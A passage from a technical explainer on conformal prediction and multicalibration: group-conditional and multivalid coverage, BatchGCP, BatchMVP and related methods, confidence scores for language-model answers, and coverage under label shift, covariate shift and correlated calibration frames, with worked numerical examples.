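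This is good evidence that the method works for large groups. It isn't good evidence about rare ones, because Jung and colleagues left out the four racial categories with the least data. The task also didn't really require a method for overlapping groups. Five racial categories and two sexes make only ten cells, so in a state as large as California, Mondrian conformal prediction might well have worked too.

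### Including the new case in the fit

BatchGCP balances coverage on the calibration data, but coverage tends to be slightly lower on new cases because they weren't used in the fit. Suppose the groups are disjoint, with 20 calibration cases each. A threshold at the 18th lowest score minimises the pinball loss for a 90% target, but by the ranking argument it covers a new case with a probability of only 18/21, or 85.7%. With ten cases per group, the threshold may be the ninth lowest score, which gives coverage of 9/11, or 81.8%.

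*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) removes this shortfall by adding the new case to the regression. Its true label is unknown, so the method tests each candidate label in turn.

1. Compute the candidate label's score for the new input.
2. Add the new input with this score to the n calibration cases, and fit the quantile regression to all n+1 cases.
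3. Include the label in the prediction set if its score is at or below the fitted threshold for the new input.

Fitting a new regression for every possible score would be very slow, but Gibbs and colleagues give an algorithm that avoids this. If the only group is the whole population, the method reduces to split conformal prediction.

The proof combines the balance condition with exchangeability.

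- When the candidate is the true label, the added case has its real score, so all n+1 cases are exchangeable.
- The regression treats these cases alike. Whichever of them is the new one, the fitted thresholds are the same.
- The balance condition says that at most a share α of the group's members score above their thresholds. Scores exactly on the threshold count as covered, so ties can only help.
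- The new case is equally likely to be any of the group's members among the n+1. If it belongs to the group, the prediction set therefore contains its true label with probability at least 1−α.

This lower limit holds for any sample size and any number of named groups. Over-coverage also has a limit if the scores are continuous. A straight line has two coefficients and can pass exactly through two points, and in the same way the fitted thresholds can coincide with as many scores as there are coefficients. These scores all count as covered, so coverage of a group G is at most:

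1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n+1) × (share of cases in G))

The denominator is roughly the number of calibration cases in the group. If a group has about 1,000 of them, its coverage can exceed a 90% target by up to 0.5 points when the list has five groups and by up to 2 points when it has 20. With 100 groups, the limit is 10 points, which allows coverage of up to 100%. The coverage guarantee still holds with a longer list, but the prediction sets may be larger. With more than n independent coefficients, the regression can fit every score exactly, and the sets include every possible value.

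The limit on excess coverage depends on the number of independent coefficients, which may be smaller than the number of groups. In the simulation with ten yes-or-no features, the 20 groups need only 11 coefficients, because the "yes" and "no" groups for each feature add up to the whole population. With 15,000 calibration cases, excess coverage is at most 0.15 points.

Gibbs and colleagues compared their method with BatchGCP on simulated data. BatchGCP under-covered noticeably when there was one coefficient for every 20 or 10 calibration cases, the same ratios as in the disjoint example above. Coverage with the new method stayed close to the target. A randomised version has exactly 1−α coverage in every group, but its prediction sets depend partly on a random draw.

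The two guarantees aren't directly comparable. The one from Gibbs and colleagues is an average over calibration sets, like the ordinary conformal guarantee, so coverage with a particular calibration set may still fall below the target. Jung and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a single calibration set gives coverage close to the target in every group. But their error bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes about 16 times as much data, and the bound requires the scores to have a smooth enough distribution.

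The same proof works for groups with soft edges. Gibbs and colleagues replace group membership with any weight function f and ask for coverage that satisfies:

average of f(x) × (1 if covered, 0 if not, minus (1−α)) = 0

The equation gives marginal coverage if f is 1 everywhere, and coverage of a group if f is 1 inside that group and 0 outside. Requiring it for every possible f would mean coverage at every input, which is the impossible case. The developer chooses how far to go between these extremes. For very flexible families of weights, the method adds a penalty to keep the regression from fitting every score, and coverage may then miss the target. Gibbs and colleagues show how to estimate the size of this deviation, so users know what coverage to expect.

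### Groups that depend on the label

So far, the groups have depended only on the input. The group "pedestrians at night" also depends on the label, which is unknown for a new case. Kandinsky conformal prediction, which Bairaktari and colleagues introduced in 2025, extends quantile regression to such groups. It is named after the painter Wassily Kandinsky, whose shapes overlap, unlike Mondrian's rectangles.

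The threshold now depends on both the input and the candidate label. When the procedure tests "pedestrian" for a photograph taken at night, it adds the coefficients for night, for pedestrians and for pedestrians at night. When it tests "car", only the coefficient for night applies. Membership can also be partial. If a record omits a person's age but indicates a 30% chance that they are over 65, the case can count towards that group with a weight of 0.3. Mondrian and class-conditional prediction are special cases of this procedure.

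Aldirawi and Guo tested Kandinsky's regression in simulations without any correction for new cases. In small samples, the miss rate for the rarest group exceeded the 10% target, as we would expect, because a regression fits its own data better than new data. Even with 6,400 labelled cases in total, the overall miss rate was 13.3%.

The second result can occur even if every group met its target. When groups overlap, overall coverage can be lower than the coverage in each group, even if every case belongs to at least one. Suppose two equally large groups share half of their members. If coverage is 100% for the shared members and 80% for the rest, each group has 90% coverage. But the shared members count once in the total and twice in the group averages, so overall coverage is only 86.7%. Developers can prevent this by including the whole population as one of the groups.

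### The union of separately calibrated sets

Aldirawi and Guo propose a simpler way to handle label-dependent groups with an exact guarantee. They calibrate each group separately, using all of its calibration cases, and then take the union of the resulting prediction sets. Each group keeps its coverage guarantee because the union only adds labels to that group's set. If the groups depend only on the input, this is the same as using the most conservative threshold.

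They compared the union with disjoint cells in a simulation where every case has three yes-or-no labels. The system predicts all three together, so there are eight possible answers. The first label applies to 55% of cases, the second to 40% and the third to 18%. The union used four groups, one for each label that applies and one for cases where none does. The disjoint version used a separate cell for each of the eight answers. The target was 90% coverage with only 100 calibration cases, and the results are averages over 500 runs.

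The union's prediction sets contained 4.59 of the eight answers on average, compared with 6.30 for the cells. On average, 47.8% of the cells had no finite threshold, compared with 0.1% of the four groups. This is because four of the eight cells contain the rare third label. With 100 cases in total, each of these cells contains three to six on average, but a finite threshold requires nine. The union pools the four cells into one group with about 18 cases, which is nearly always enough.

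Both methods were more cautious than necessary with the rare label. The union missed 6.2% of the cases that had it, and the cells missed 0.5%, because a cell without a usable threshold adds its answer to every set. A shared threshold missed 12.1%. The union made good use of a small calibration set, but with so little data its sets were still not very informative, since they contained more than half of the possible answers.

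Aldirawi and Guo also tried combining the union with quantile regression. They fitted group coefficients on one part of the data and calibrated each group on the rest, which preserves the exact guarantee. With 100 cases in total, the average set grew to about 6.0 answers. With 1,600 cases, it had 4.6 to 4.9 answers, compared with 3.7 to 4.2 for the plain union. In this setting, the regression's more even thresholds didn't make up for its disadvantages, such as leaving fewer cases for calibration.

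A test of the union on real data used 2,428 retinal photographs graded from 0 to 4 for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The error was the distance in grades from the true grade to the nearest grade in the prediction set, rather than a count of misses, and the target was an average of at most 0.1 in each group. With a shared threshold, the average for the severe grades, 3 and 4, was 0.208. The union used four groups: grade 0, grades 1 to 3, grades 2 to 4, and grades 3 and 4. It reduced the average for the severe grades to 0.036 and kept it below 0.06 in every group.

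A division into three disjoint severity levels also reached 0.036 for the severe grades, so the union protected more groups but did not protect this one better. A separate threshold for each grade was impossible because grade 3 had about 24 calibration images on average, and a loss that can be as high as 4 requires at least 39 for this target. Aldirawi and Guo could not verify which images the classifier had seen in training, so they present these results only as a description of this collection of photographs.

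## Multicalibration and multivalid coverage

In the example with night and rain, quantile regression reached 90% coverage at night by always covering dry nights and covering rainy nights only 80% of the time. A guarantee for a group's average coverage allows this. A stricter guarantee requires the right coverage within every group at each threshold the method issues. The idea comes from research on predicted probabilities, where the corresponding property is called multicalibration.

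### Calibrated probabilities

A model that predicts the probability of an event is calibrated if the event happens as often as predicted. Among cases with a prediction of 30%, it should happen in 30%, and likewise for every other predicted value. A model can be calibrated for the whole population and wrong for each group within it, as in this invented example:

| Predicted probability | Events in group A | Events in group B | Events in both groups |
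|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| 70% | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 140 of 200 (70%) |

Every prediction is off by ten percentage points, in opposite directions for the two groups. The model still satisfies multiaccuracy, because the average prediction and the event rate are both 50% in each group.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* out of concern about discrimination. Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within every group of a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. A lender could give everyone in a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a loan, equal to the community's average repayment rate. These predictions are calibrated for the community, but they hurt its creditworthy members. If the lender can identify those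 members from the data, it can add them to the collection as a group, and the predictions must then be calibrated for them too.

With finite data, calibration can only be approximate. A common measure of the error is:

calibration error of a group = sum over predicted values v of (share of the group's cases with prediction v) × (v − frequency of the event among them)²

In the table, this error is 0.01 for each group and zero for the two groups together.

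### Patching the predictions

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give an algorithm that corrects an existing model.

1. Round the predictions to a grid of values, such as 5%, 15%, 25% and so on.
2. For every group and grid value, take the group's cases with that prediction and compare the prediction with the frequency of the event. Skip combinations with very few cases.
3. If the two differ by more than a set tolerance, shift the prediction for these cases to the observed frequency. This correction is a patch.
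4. Repeat until no combination exceeds the tolerance.

In the table, four patches are enough. But when groups overlap, a patch for elderly patients also changes the predictions for some diabetic patients and may spoil an earlier correction. The algorithm still cannot cycle, because every patch lowers the average squared error of the predictions.

- Among the patched cases, the average squared error is the variance of the outcome plus the square of the gap between prediction and frequency.
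- The patch closes the gap. It doesn't affect the variance or any other case.
- The overall squared error therefore falls by (share of all cases patched) × (gap)².
- This error is at most 1 at the start and can never be negative. If every patch covers at least 1% of cases and closes a gap of at least 10 points, it removes at least 0.0001, so there can be no more than 10,000 patches.

Each patch in the table lowers the squared error by 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025, so the four together lower it from 0.21 to 0.20. Rounding and estimation errors complicate the full proof but don't change the argument.

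To use the result on new cases, a developer has to keep the patches. According to *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024), developers usually store them in a list and apply them to each new prediction in the same order.

The patches that make a model multicalibrated also lower its squared error, so multicalibration need not make the model less accurate. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the same is true of any proper loss, meaning any loss that is lowest on average when the model predicts the true probabilities. But this argument assumes that the developer knows the true frequencies, and with few examples, a patch may fit noise.

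Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove how many labelled examples are enough. The number grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding many groups requires relatively few extra examples. Halving the share of the smallest group multiplies the number by 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45. One reason the algorithm needs so many examples is that each patch changes which cases have the same prediction, so nobody can list in advance all the frequencies it will need to estimate.

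### From probabilities to thresholds

To apply the idea to prediction sets, we replace the event with "the true label scores at or below the threshold". The desired frequency is then 1−α for every threshold. Jung and colleagues, who developed BatchGCP, define the error of a group as follows:

quantile calibration error of a group = sum over thresholds v of (share of the group's cases with threshold v) × (1−α − coverage among them)²

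A threshold rule is approximately quantile multicalibrated if no group's error exceeds a tolerance divided by the group's share of the population. Its prediction sets then have approximately multivalid coverage, which means coverage near 1−α in every group at every threshold value. Averaging over the thresholds gives group-conditional coverage, so multivalid coverage is stronger.

Suppose a method ignores the input, outputs every label in a random 90% of cases and outputs an empty set in the rest. It has exactly 90% coverage in every group, but it does not have multivalid coverage because its coverage is 100% at one of its two thresholds and zero at the other.

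### BatchMVP step by step

BatchMVP, the patching algorithm for thresholds, needs only a calibration set. Earlier algorithms for multivalid coverage worked online and needed the true label after each prediction.

1. Start with any threshold rule, such as one shared threshold, and round its thresholds to a grid.
2. For every group and grid value, compute the coverage among the group's calibration cases with that threshold.
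3. Find the combination with the largest value of (share of all cases) × (coverage − (1−α))².
4. Move the threshold of these cases to the grid value that brings their coverage closest to 1−α.
5. Repeat until every group's quantile calibration error is within the tolerance.

The road example from the discussion of quantile regression shows how this works, using the same three groups and 90% target. Errors reach 1 metre on dry days, 2 metres on dry nights and rainy days, and 4 metres on rainy nights. Starting from the shared threshold of 2.4 metres, BatchMVP needs six patches. Where two combinations tie, the table shows the result of choosing one of them.

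| Patch | Dry day | Dry night | Rainy day | Rainy night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.4 m (100%) | 2.4 m (100%) | 2.4 m (100%) | 2.4 m (60%) |
| 1. Night cases at 2.4 m | 2.4 m (100%) | 3.2 m (100%) | 2.4 m (100%) | 3.2 m (80%) |
| 2. All cases at 2.4 m | 1.6 m (100%) | 3.2 m (100%) | 1.6 m (80%) | 3.2 m (80%) |
| 3. Rain cases at 1.6 m | 1.6 m (100%) | 3.2 m (100%) | 1.8 m (90%) | 3.2 m (80%) |
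| 4. Rain cases at 3.2 m | 1.6 m (100%) | 3.2 m (100%) | 1.8 m (90%) | 3.6 m (90%) |
| 5. All cases at 1.6 m | 0.9 m (90%) | 3.2 m (100%) | 1.8 m (90%) | 3.6 m (90%) |
| 6. All cases at 3.2 m | 0.9 m (90%) | 1.8 m (90%) | 1.8 m (90%) | 3.6 m (90%) |

The final thresholds are the same as with four separate cells, and rainy nights reach 90% coverage although nobody named that combination. The algorithm could adjust their threshold separately in the fourth patch because they were the only rainy cases with the night threshold. This isn't guaranteed for unnamed combinations. If the developer had named only "all cases" and "night", BatchMVP would have stopped after the second patch, with 80% coverage on rainy nights. Overcoverage and undercoverage can still cancel out among cases that have the same threshold and belong to the same named groups.

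### Why small groups get a weaker guarantee

The tolerance limits how far coverage can be from the target for a given group and threshold:

|coverage − (1−α)| ≤ √(tolerance / share of all cases that are in the group and have this threshold)

With a tolerance of 0.0001, coverage can be off by up to 5 points if the combination makes up 4% of all cases, 10 points if it makes up 1%, and 32 points if it makes up 0.1%. At 0.01%, the bound is 100 points, so there is no guarantee. The bounds can be especially loose for a rare group because its few cases may be spread over many thresholds. Jung and colleagues explain that some such weakening is unavoidable when the algorithm learns from finite data.

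The proof that BatchMVP stops uses the pinball loss in place of the squared error. It also requires the distribution of scores for each input to be smooth, which the proof for probabilities doesn't. Smooth here means that, after scaling the scores to lie between 0 and 1, the probability that a score falls in an interval is at most ρ times the interval's length.

- To close a coverage gap of 10 points, the threshold has to move by at least 0.1/ρ, because a shorter interval can't contain enough scores.
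- As the threshold moves, the pinball loss falls at a rate equal to the remaining gap, which shrinks from 0.1 to zero.
- The loss on the patched cases therefore falls by at least 0.1²/(2ρ).

If many scores were nearly equal, a tiny shift in the threshold could close the gap while hardly changing the loss, so the loss would not limit the number of patches. If 15% of the scores were exactly equal, coverage might jump from 80% to 95%, with no threshold giving 90%. Jung and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to the scores to smooth their distribution.

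The theorem on sample size requires about 9 × 10¹⁸ calibration cases for 20 groups, a tolerance of 0.01 and the smoothest possible scores, so it is no help in planning data collection. Jung and colleagues acknowledge the large constant and offer a second bound that uses the number of patches the algorithm actually made. But for 15,000 cases and 46 patches, roughly the figures in their simulation, that bound also exceeds the largest possible error. In practice, the case for BatchMVP therefore depends on measured coverage.

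### How BatchMVP performed

Jung and colleagues ran BatchMVP in the same two experiments as BatchGCP. In the simulation with 20 groups, they used a grid of 100 thresholds. Coverage in some groups was up to one point away from the target, slightly worse than with BatchGCP. The algorithm stopped after 46 patches on average, below the limit of 1,000.

They also measured coverage for each combination of group and threshold. With BatchMVP, large deviations occurred only in combinations with few cases. The shared threshold and the most cautious threshold had large deviations even in common combinations. BatchGCP did almost as well as BatchMVP, although it has no guarantee at individual thresholds. It probably helped that each feature in the simulation added a fixed amount to the variance of the noise, because a sum of group coefficients can then approximate the right thresholds fairly well, which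 it can't do in the road example.

In the census experiment, with a grid of 300 thresholds, BatchMVP had coverage very close to the target in all seven groups in California and stopped after 11 patches on average. It had lower quantile calibration error than BatchGCP, but BatchGCP had slightly better coverage per group. Both took only a few seconds to calibrate. These results support BatchMVP for large groups, but its advantage over BatchGCP, a simpler regression, was small.

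### Choosing between a probability and a prediction set

A calibrated probability lets a planner weigh the possible outcomes by the losses they cause. Suppose that failing to react to an event causes a loss of two units and reacting needlessly causes a loss of one. Reacting then has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of the event is above one third. The forecaster in the first table gives some members of group A a probability of 30%, so the planner does not react. The true probability is 40%, so the expected loss is 0.8 units per case, compared with 0.6 if the planner had reacted. Multicalibration prevents such mistakes for the named groups, and if the losses change, the planner can use the same probabilities with a new cut-off.

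A prediction set has an error level chosen before calibration, and changing that level requires a new threshold. A planner also can't tell from the set whether an included label has a probability of 3% or 60%. But split conformal prediction and its Mondrian version have exact guarantees for any sample size, while guarantees for calibrated probabilities are approximate and take more data. Prediction sets also handle many classes easily. Multicalibration is much harder with many classes because the number of examples it needs usually grows exponentially with the number of labels, according to *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024).

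Class-conditional coverage limits the miss rate for pedestrians, while a calibrated probability estimates how likely a pedestrian is given the model's output, which is usually what a planner needs. But if pedestrians are more common near schools, these probabilities can be wrong there unless "near a school" is one of the groups.

### Does patching improve a well-trained model?

Training lowers a model's loss, and correcting any calibration error that remains in a group would lower it further. A well-trained model should therefore have few such errors left. Some theorems support this for neural networks, but they assume idealised training.

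Hansen and colleagues tested multicalibration on five tabular, two text and two image datasets, all with yes-or-no outcomes. They defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups for each dataset and ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times. They compared both the original patching algorithm and a newer family of algorithms with ordinary recalibration methods, which ignore groups. Isotonic regression, for example, maps the model's scores to observed frequencies using a function that never decreases.

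The table gives some of their results for a survey of medical expenditure. The first figure is the worst group's calibration error, measured as a smoothed average gap in percentage points, and the figure in brackets is overall accuracy.

| Model | No correction | Patching | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 8.6 (86.4%) | 10.4 (83.5%) | 8.9 (86.4%) |
| Logistic regression | 8.3 (86.6%) | 10.4 (83.5%) | 9.7 (86.3%) |
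| Support vector machine | 18.6 (85.7%) | 10.4 (83.5%) | 21.8 (84.7%) |
| Naive Bayes | 28.7 (71.4%) | 10.4 (83.5%) | 12.2 (83.1%) |

Patching did not help the two models that were already well calibrated, but it greatly improved the other two. Isotonic regression achieved most of the same improvement for naive Bayes. The patching results are identical for all models, probably because the best setting in the search used all the training data for patching and none for the original model. If so, patching replaced the poor models instead of correcting them.

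Hansen and colleagues conclude that multicalibration algorithms don't improve simple neural networks on tabular data. But in their results on a dataset of mortgage applications, the worst group's error fell by 3 to 7 points for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression.

Larger models benefited more often. Patching reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments with images and text, for example from 7 to 2 points for a vision transformer that detects cancer in tissue images. Isotonic regression helped in four of the six. For a language model that detects toxic comments, it reduced the error from 6.0 to 3.2 points, compared with 4.3 for patching.

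Patching also takes data away from training. For a neural network on the mortgage data, the split with the best group calibration lowered accuracy by about two points. Reusing the training data for patching usually either had no benefit or increased the worst group's error. The results depended heavily on the algorithm's settings, and searching through them took hours. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying isotonic regression first and then checking whether the worst group is acceptable. They left out groups with less than 0.5% of the data because the algorithms overfit on them, so the study provides no evidence about very rare groups.

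*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) accepts the finding that ordinary recalibration sometimes works better. It attributes part of the difficulty to existing algorithms having to round the predictions to a few values again after every patch.

### Confidence in the output of language models

Language models need such corrections because they often hallucinate, stating falsehoods with high confidence. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) estimate the probability that an answer is correct. They start from an existing confidence score and adjust it for groups defined by topic. They then add groups based on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering. Another language model sorts the answers into these groups by checking, for example, whether the reasoning expresses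 uncertainty or revises an earlier claim.

The extra groups are useful because errors can cancel out within a topic. The researchers looked at computer security answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, focusing on those with confidence between 70% and 80% after patching by topic. Average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so the score seemed reliable. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the reasoning included several plausible answers, and 90.6% otherwise. These figures imply that about 39% of the answers were in the less accurate group.

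On four question-answering benchmarks, adding the reasoning groups lowered the average squared error by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with using topics alone. Calibration by topic stayed about the same. The method only needs the wording of the written reasoning to remain statistically related to the errors, even if the reasoning doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. New training could change that relationship.

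In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) had two language models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, write biographies of 8,541 people, and split each biography into separate claims. They estimated the probability that each claim is true. They also shortened each biography by keeping only claims above a confidence cut-off, which they chose so that all the remaining claims would be true with a set probability. They formed 77 overlapping groups from attributes such as sex.

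For Llama's claims, one standard recalibration method had an average squared calibration error of 0.00022 overall, or a typical gap of about 1.5 percentage points. In the worst group, the error was 0.058, or about 24 points. Adding the groups to the recalibration reduced the worst group's error to 0.0063, or about 8 points, and slightly reduced the overall error.

The shortened biographies showed a similar problem. Standard conformal methods had almost exactly the intended coverage overall, but average coverage within groups was off by up to 10 points. Methods that used the groups reduced this error for both models and every confidence score, although the reduction was smaller than for the probabilities. Liu and Wu think this may be because they had fewer biographies than claims for calibration. Their version of multivalid coverage is weaker than Jung and colleagues' because it requires the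 right coverage in each group but not at each threshold.

A language model judged which claims were true, so coverage was measured against its verdicts and could be wrong where they are. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024), which introduced multicalibrated confidence scores for language models, cautions that the guarantees hold for prompts distributed like those in the calibration set, but not for prompts designed to mislead the model.

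## When calibration data and field data differ

All the guarantees so far assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases, but some methods require a closer resemblance than others. Class-conditional coverage needs a weaker assumption than marginal coverage, so it still holds after some changes that invalidate marginal coverage. However, developers often collect examples of rare classes in ways that violate even this weaker assumption.

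### What has to stay the same

For marginal coverage, the new case must be exchangeable with all the calibration cases. For class-conditional coverage, it only has to be exchangeable with the calibration cases of its own true class, because its score is ranked only against theirs. Likewise, coverage with group thresholds requires exchangeability only within the group.

Separate thresholds for each class keep their coverage guarantee when class frequencies change, as long as each class looks the same in the field as it did in calibration. Statisticians call this kind of change label shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, consider it a reasonable assumption in medicine, where diseases cause symptoms. In a pandemic, many more patients may have a disease, but it still causes the same symptoms.

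- The score function is fixed before calibration. If the images of a class look the same as before, their scores have the same distribution as before.
- The score of a new case is then exchangeable with the calibration scores of its class, so its coverage is at least 1−α.
- Overall coverage, as an average over the classes, is then also at least 1−α, whatever the class frequencies in the field.

A shared threshold has no such protection. In the earlier example with 960 cars and 40 wheelchair users, the pooled threshold covered 92.6% of cars and 30.0% of wheelchair users, while separate thresholds covered 90.1% and 92.5%. If we take these as the true coverage of each class, overall coverage depends on the location as follows:

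| Wheelchair users among all cases | Pooled threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 4%, as in calibration | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| 20%, near a hospital | 80.1% | 90.6% |
| 50%, at its entrance | 61.3% | 91.3% |

Marginal coverage can also rise if the well-covered class becomes more common. Podkopaev and Ramdas expect changes in class frequencies to have little effect in either direction when a classifier separates the classes almost perfectly.

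A group's guarantee depends on the mix of cases inside the group. In the earlier road example, dry and rainy nights were equally common, and quantile regression reached 90% coverage at night by covering all dry nights and 80% of rainy ones. In a wet season with rain on four nights out of five, coverage at night would fall to 84%. Calibrating each of the four cells separately would still give 90%, because the weather changes only how often each cell occurs.

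### New appearances under an old label

Suppose developers calibrated the class "scooter" on images of kick scooters. A new type with a seat and a cargo box then becomes popular, and labellers also label it "scooter". The class may be as common as before, but its images have changed, so new scores are no longer exchangeable with the calibration scores.

If the new type makes up a share s of scooters in the field, coverage of the class can be as low as (1−s)(1−α), when the prediction sets miss every scooter of the new type. With a 90% target and a 20% share, that is 72%. More calibration images of kick scooters would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong threshold. The developers need images of the new type, and if they want it to have its own guarantee, they have to make it a separate class or group.

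Retraining the model also changes the scores, even when the field data stay the same. Developers can reuse the old calibration images if they were not in the new training data, but they have to score the images again with the new model and recompute the threshold.

### Rare cases that someone went looking for

Random sampling yields few examples of a rare class, so developers search for more. Depending on the search rule, the examples they find can be easier or harder than those the system will process in the field. Suppose all the cases of a class are ordered from lowest score to highest, and the calibration set is large, with a 90% coverage target.

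- Engineers search recorded footage for images in which the model itself reports a wheelchair user. If this finds only the easiest 80% of cases, the threshold covers 90% of those, or 72% of the class.
- Engineers send all of the model's failures to the training set, and the calibration set loses the hardest 10% of cases. The threshold then covers 81% of the class.
- Engineers add failures to the calibration set until half of it comes from the hardest 10% of cases. The threshold rises and covers 98% of the class, at the cost of larger prediction sets.

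Only the last rule is conservative, and even that is uncertain if the failures came from an older model, because those cases may be easy for the current one.

If developers know the selection rates, they can correct for them. Suppose they keep every failure and a random one in 20 of the other cases. Out of 2,000 wheelchair users with a failure rate of 10%, they keep 200 failures and 90 successes. Weighting each success by 20 restores the original proportions. But weighting can't make up for cases that had no chance of selection, such as wheelchair users whom neither the model nor a human ever noticed.

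Survey researchers face a similar problem. *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Lee, Jung and Hong, 2026) uses the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, which deliberately samples minority groups in the United States at higher rates, but gives everyone within a demographic group roughly the same chance of selection. A developer could copy this design by searching harder for wheelchair users than for cars, but choosing at random among the wheelchair users.

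Synthetic and staged examples are harder to correct because no selection rate links them to real cases. A simulated pedestrian in rain, or an actor on a test track, may be easier or harder for the model than a real one. Developers can still use such examples to propose a threshold, which they then test on real cases.

### Counting encounters instead of frames

A camera recording 30 frames per second takes 300 pictures of a pedestrian in ten seconds. The pictures show the same person in the same light, so their scores are similar. If most of the calibration scores come from a few such people, the score of a new pedestrian on another day is not exchangeable with those scores.

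In the extreme case, all frames of an encounter have the same score. Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 frames of pedestrians, 200 from each of five encounters. With a 90% target, the threshold is the 901st lowest score, which belongs to the encounter with the highest score. A new encounter is equally likely to rank anywhere among the six, so coverage is 5/6, or 83.3%, instead of 90%. Realised coverage also has a 33% chance of being below 80%, which would practically never happen with 1,000 independent examples.

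Coverage tests are also weaker when many of their images come from the same encounter. If the 299 images behind a claim of 99% coverage come from only ten encounters, and the frames within each encounter are identical, the test supports a claim of only 74%. Randomly splitting frames into calibration and test sets can hide the problem, because the same people then appear in both sets. Developers can avoid this by keeping all frames from an encounter in the same set.

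Real frames from the same encounter differ somewhat, so their value lies between these extremes. A standard survey-sampling formula estimates the equivalent number of independent frames by dividing the total by 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between two frames of the same encounter. With 30 encounters of 100 frames and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 frames are worth about 59 independent ones for measuring coverage.

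Several methods make encounters the unit of calibration:

- Pick one random frame from each encounter and calibrate as usual. The guarantee then applies to a random frame from a new encounter. This is simple but ignores most of the data.
- Keep all frames, but give each encounter the same total weight. With K encounters, each frame gets a weight of 1/(K+1) divided by the number of frames in its encounter, and the remaining 1/(K+1) goes to an infinite score that stands for the new encounter. The threshold is the lowest score at which the weights add up to at least 1−α.
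- Give each encounter the score of its worst frame. The guarantee then says that, with probability at least 1−α, the prediction sets contain the true label in every frame of a new encounter.

With a 90% target, each of these methods needs at least nine encounters to produce a finite threshold, no matter how many frames they contain. Dunn and colleagues (2022) study two-level data like this and develop methods that share information across groups.

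Encounters may be related to one another. Ten pedestrians from one drive share the weather, the street and the camera. If the vehicles will operate in new cities, the cities are the independent units, so thousands of encounters from three cities count as only three examples. Lee and colleagues face the same problem in the health survey, which selects counties first, then areas within them, then households and finally people. They conclude that developers can't apply existing weighted methods to such data without explicit assumptions about the sampling, and they analyse a simplified version of the design.

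### Weights for a change in inputs

When field inputs have a different distribution but the relationship between input and label stays the same, statisticians speak of covariate shift. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for it by giving each calibration case a weight:

weight = (likelihood of the input in the field) / (likelihood of the input in the calibration data)

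In the ordinary ranking argument, each of the n+1 cases is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the chance is proportional to the case's weight, because an input that is more common in the field than in the calibration data is more likely to have come from the field. The method therefore uses a weighted rank. It adds an infinite score with the new input's weight, then sets the threshold at the lowest score where the cumulative weight reaches 1−α of the total. If the weights are correct, marginal coverage in the field is at least 1−α.

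Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wings. They artificially changed the mix of test inputs and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a 90% target. Average coverage was 82.2% without weights and 90.8% with the true weights. Developers usually don't know the true weights, but they can train a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from unlabelled field inputs. If the classifier gives an input probability p of coming from the field, the estimated weight is p/(1−p). Average coverage with weights estimated this way was 91.0%.

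Estimating the weights is much harder for photographs than for the airfoil data, which have only five features, and exact coverage is no longer guaranteed when the weights are wrong. But if only the proportions of known groups have changed, the weight for each group is its share of the field data divided by its share of the calibration data.

Weighting also makes the calibration set less informative. A common rule of thumb is:

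effective number of cases = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 calibration images show night scenes, but half of the field images do. Night images get a weight of 5 and day images a weight of 0.56, so the effective number of calibration images is 360. In the airfoil experiment, coverage with the true weights varied between calibration sets about as much as ordinary coverage did with calibration sets of the effective size. The earlier correction for selected failures leaves a smaller effective number, 110 from 290 wheelchair users.

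Weighted conformal prediction still guarantees only marginal coverage. Suppose errors in distance estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre by day and between 0 and 2 metres at night. The unweighted threshold from the calibration data above is 0.95 metres, which covers only 71% of field cases. The weighted threshold of 1.6 metres restores 90% coverage overall, but it covers all day cases and only 80% of night cases. Separate thresholds of 0.9 metres for day and 1.8 metres for night give 90% coverage both by day and at night, without weights.

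*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies how much weighting weakens the coverage guarantee when a developer calibrates only once. In one example, the weight is about 21 in a small region and 0.99 elsewhere, which implies that the region makes up roughly 0.05% of calibration inputs and 1% of field inputs. Bounds based on the largest weight effectively shrink the calibration set by a factor of 21. The new bounds depend mostly on how much the weights vary overall, and by the rule of thumb above, the effective size of the calibration set falls by only about a sixth.

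That is reassuring for overall coverage but not for the region, which would supply one calibration case in 2,000. With 100 calibration cases, a new input from the region would carry more than 17% of the total weight, so the infinite score would determine the threshold for a 90% target and the prediction set would include every label. If an input occurs in the field but never in the calibration data, its weight is infinite and the method doesn't apply.

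### Weights for a change in class frequencies

Podkopaev and Ramdas adapt the same idea to label shift. Angelopoulos and colleagues present the two corrections as one recipe, with weights proportional to the likelihood ratio between field and calibration data. For label shift, the weight of a case depends only on its class:

weight of a class = (frequency in the field) / (frequency in the calibration data)

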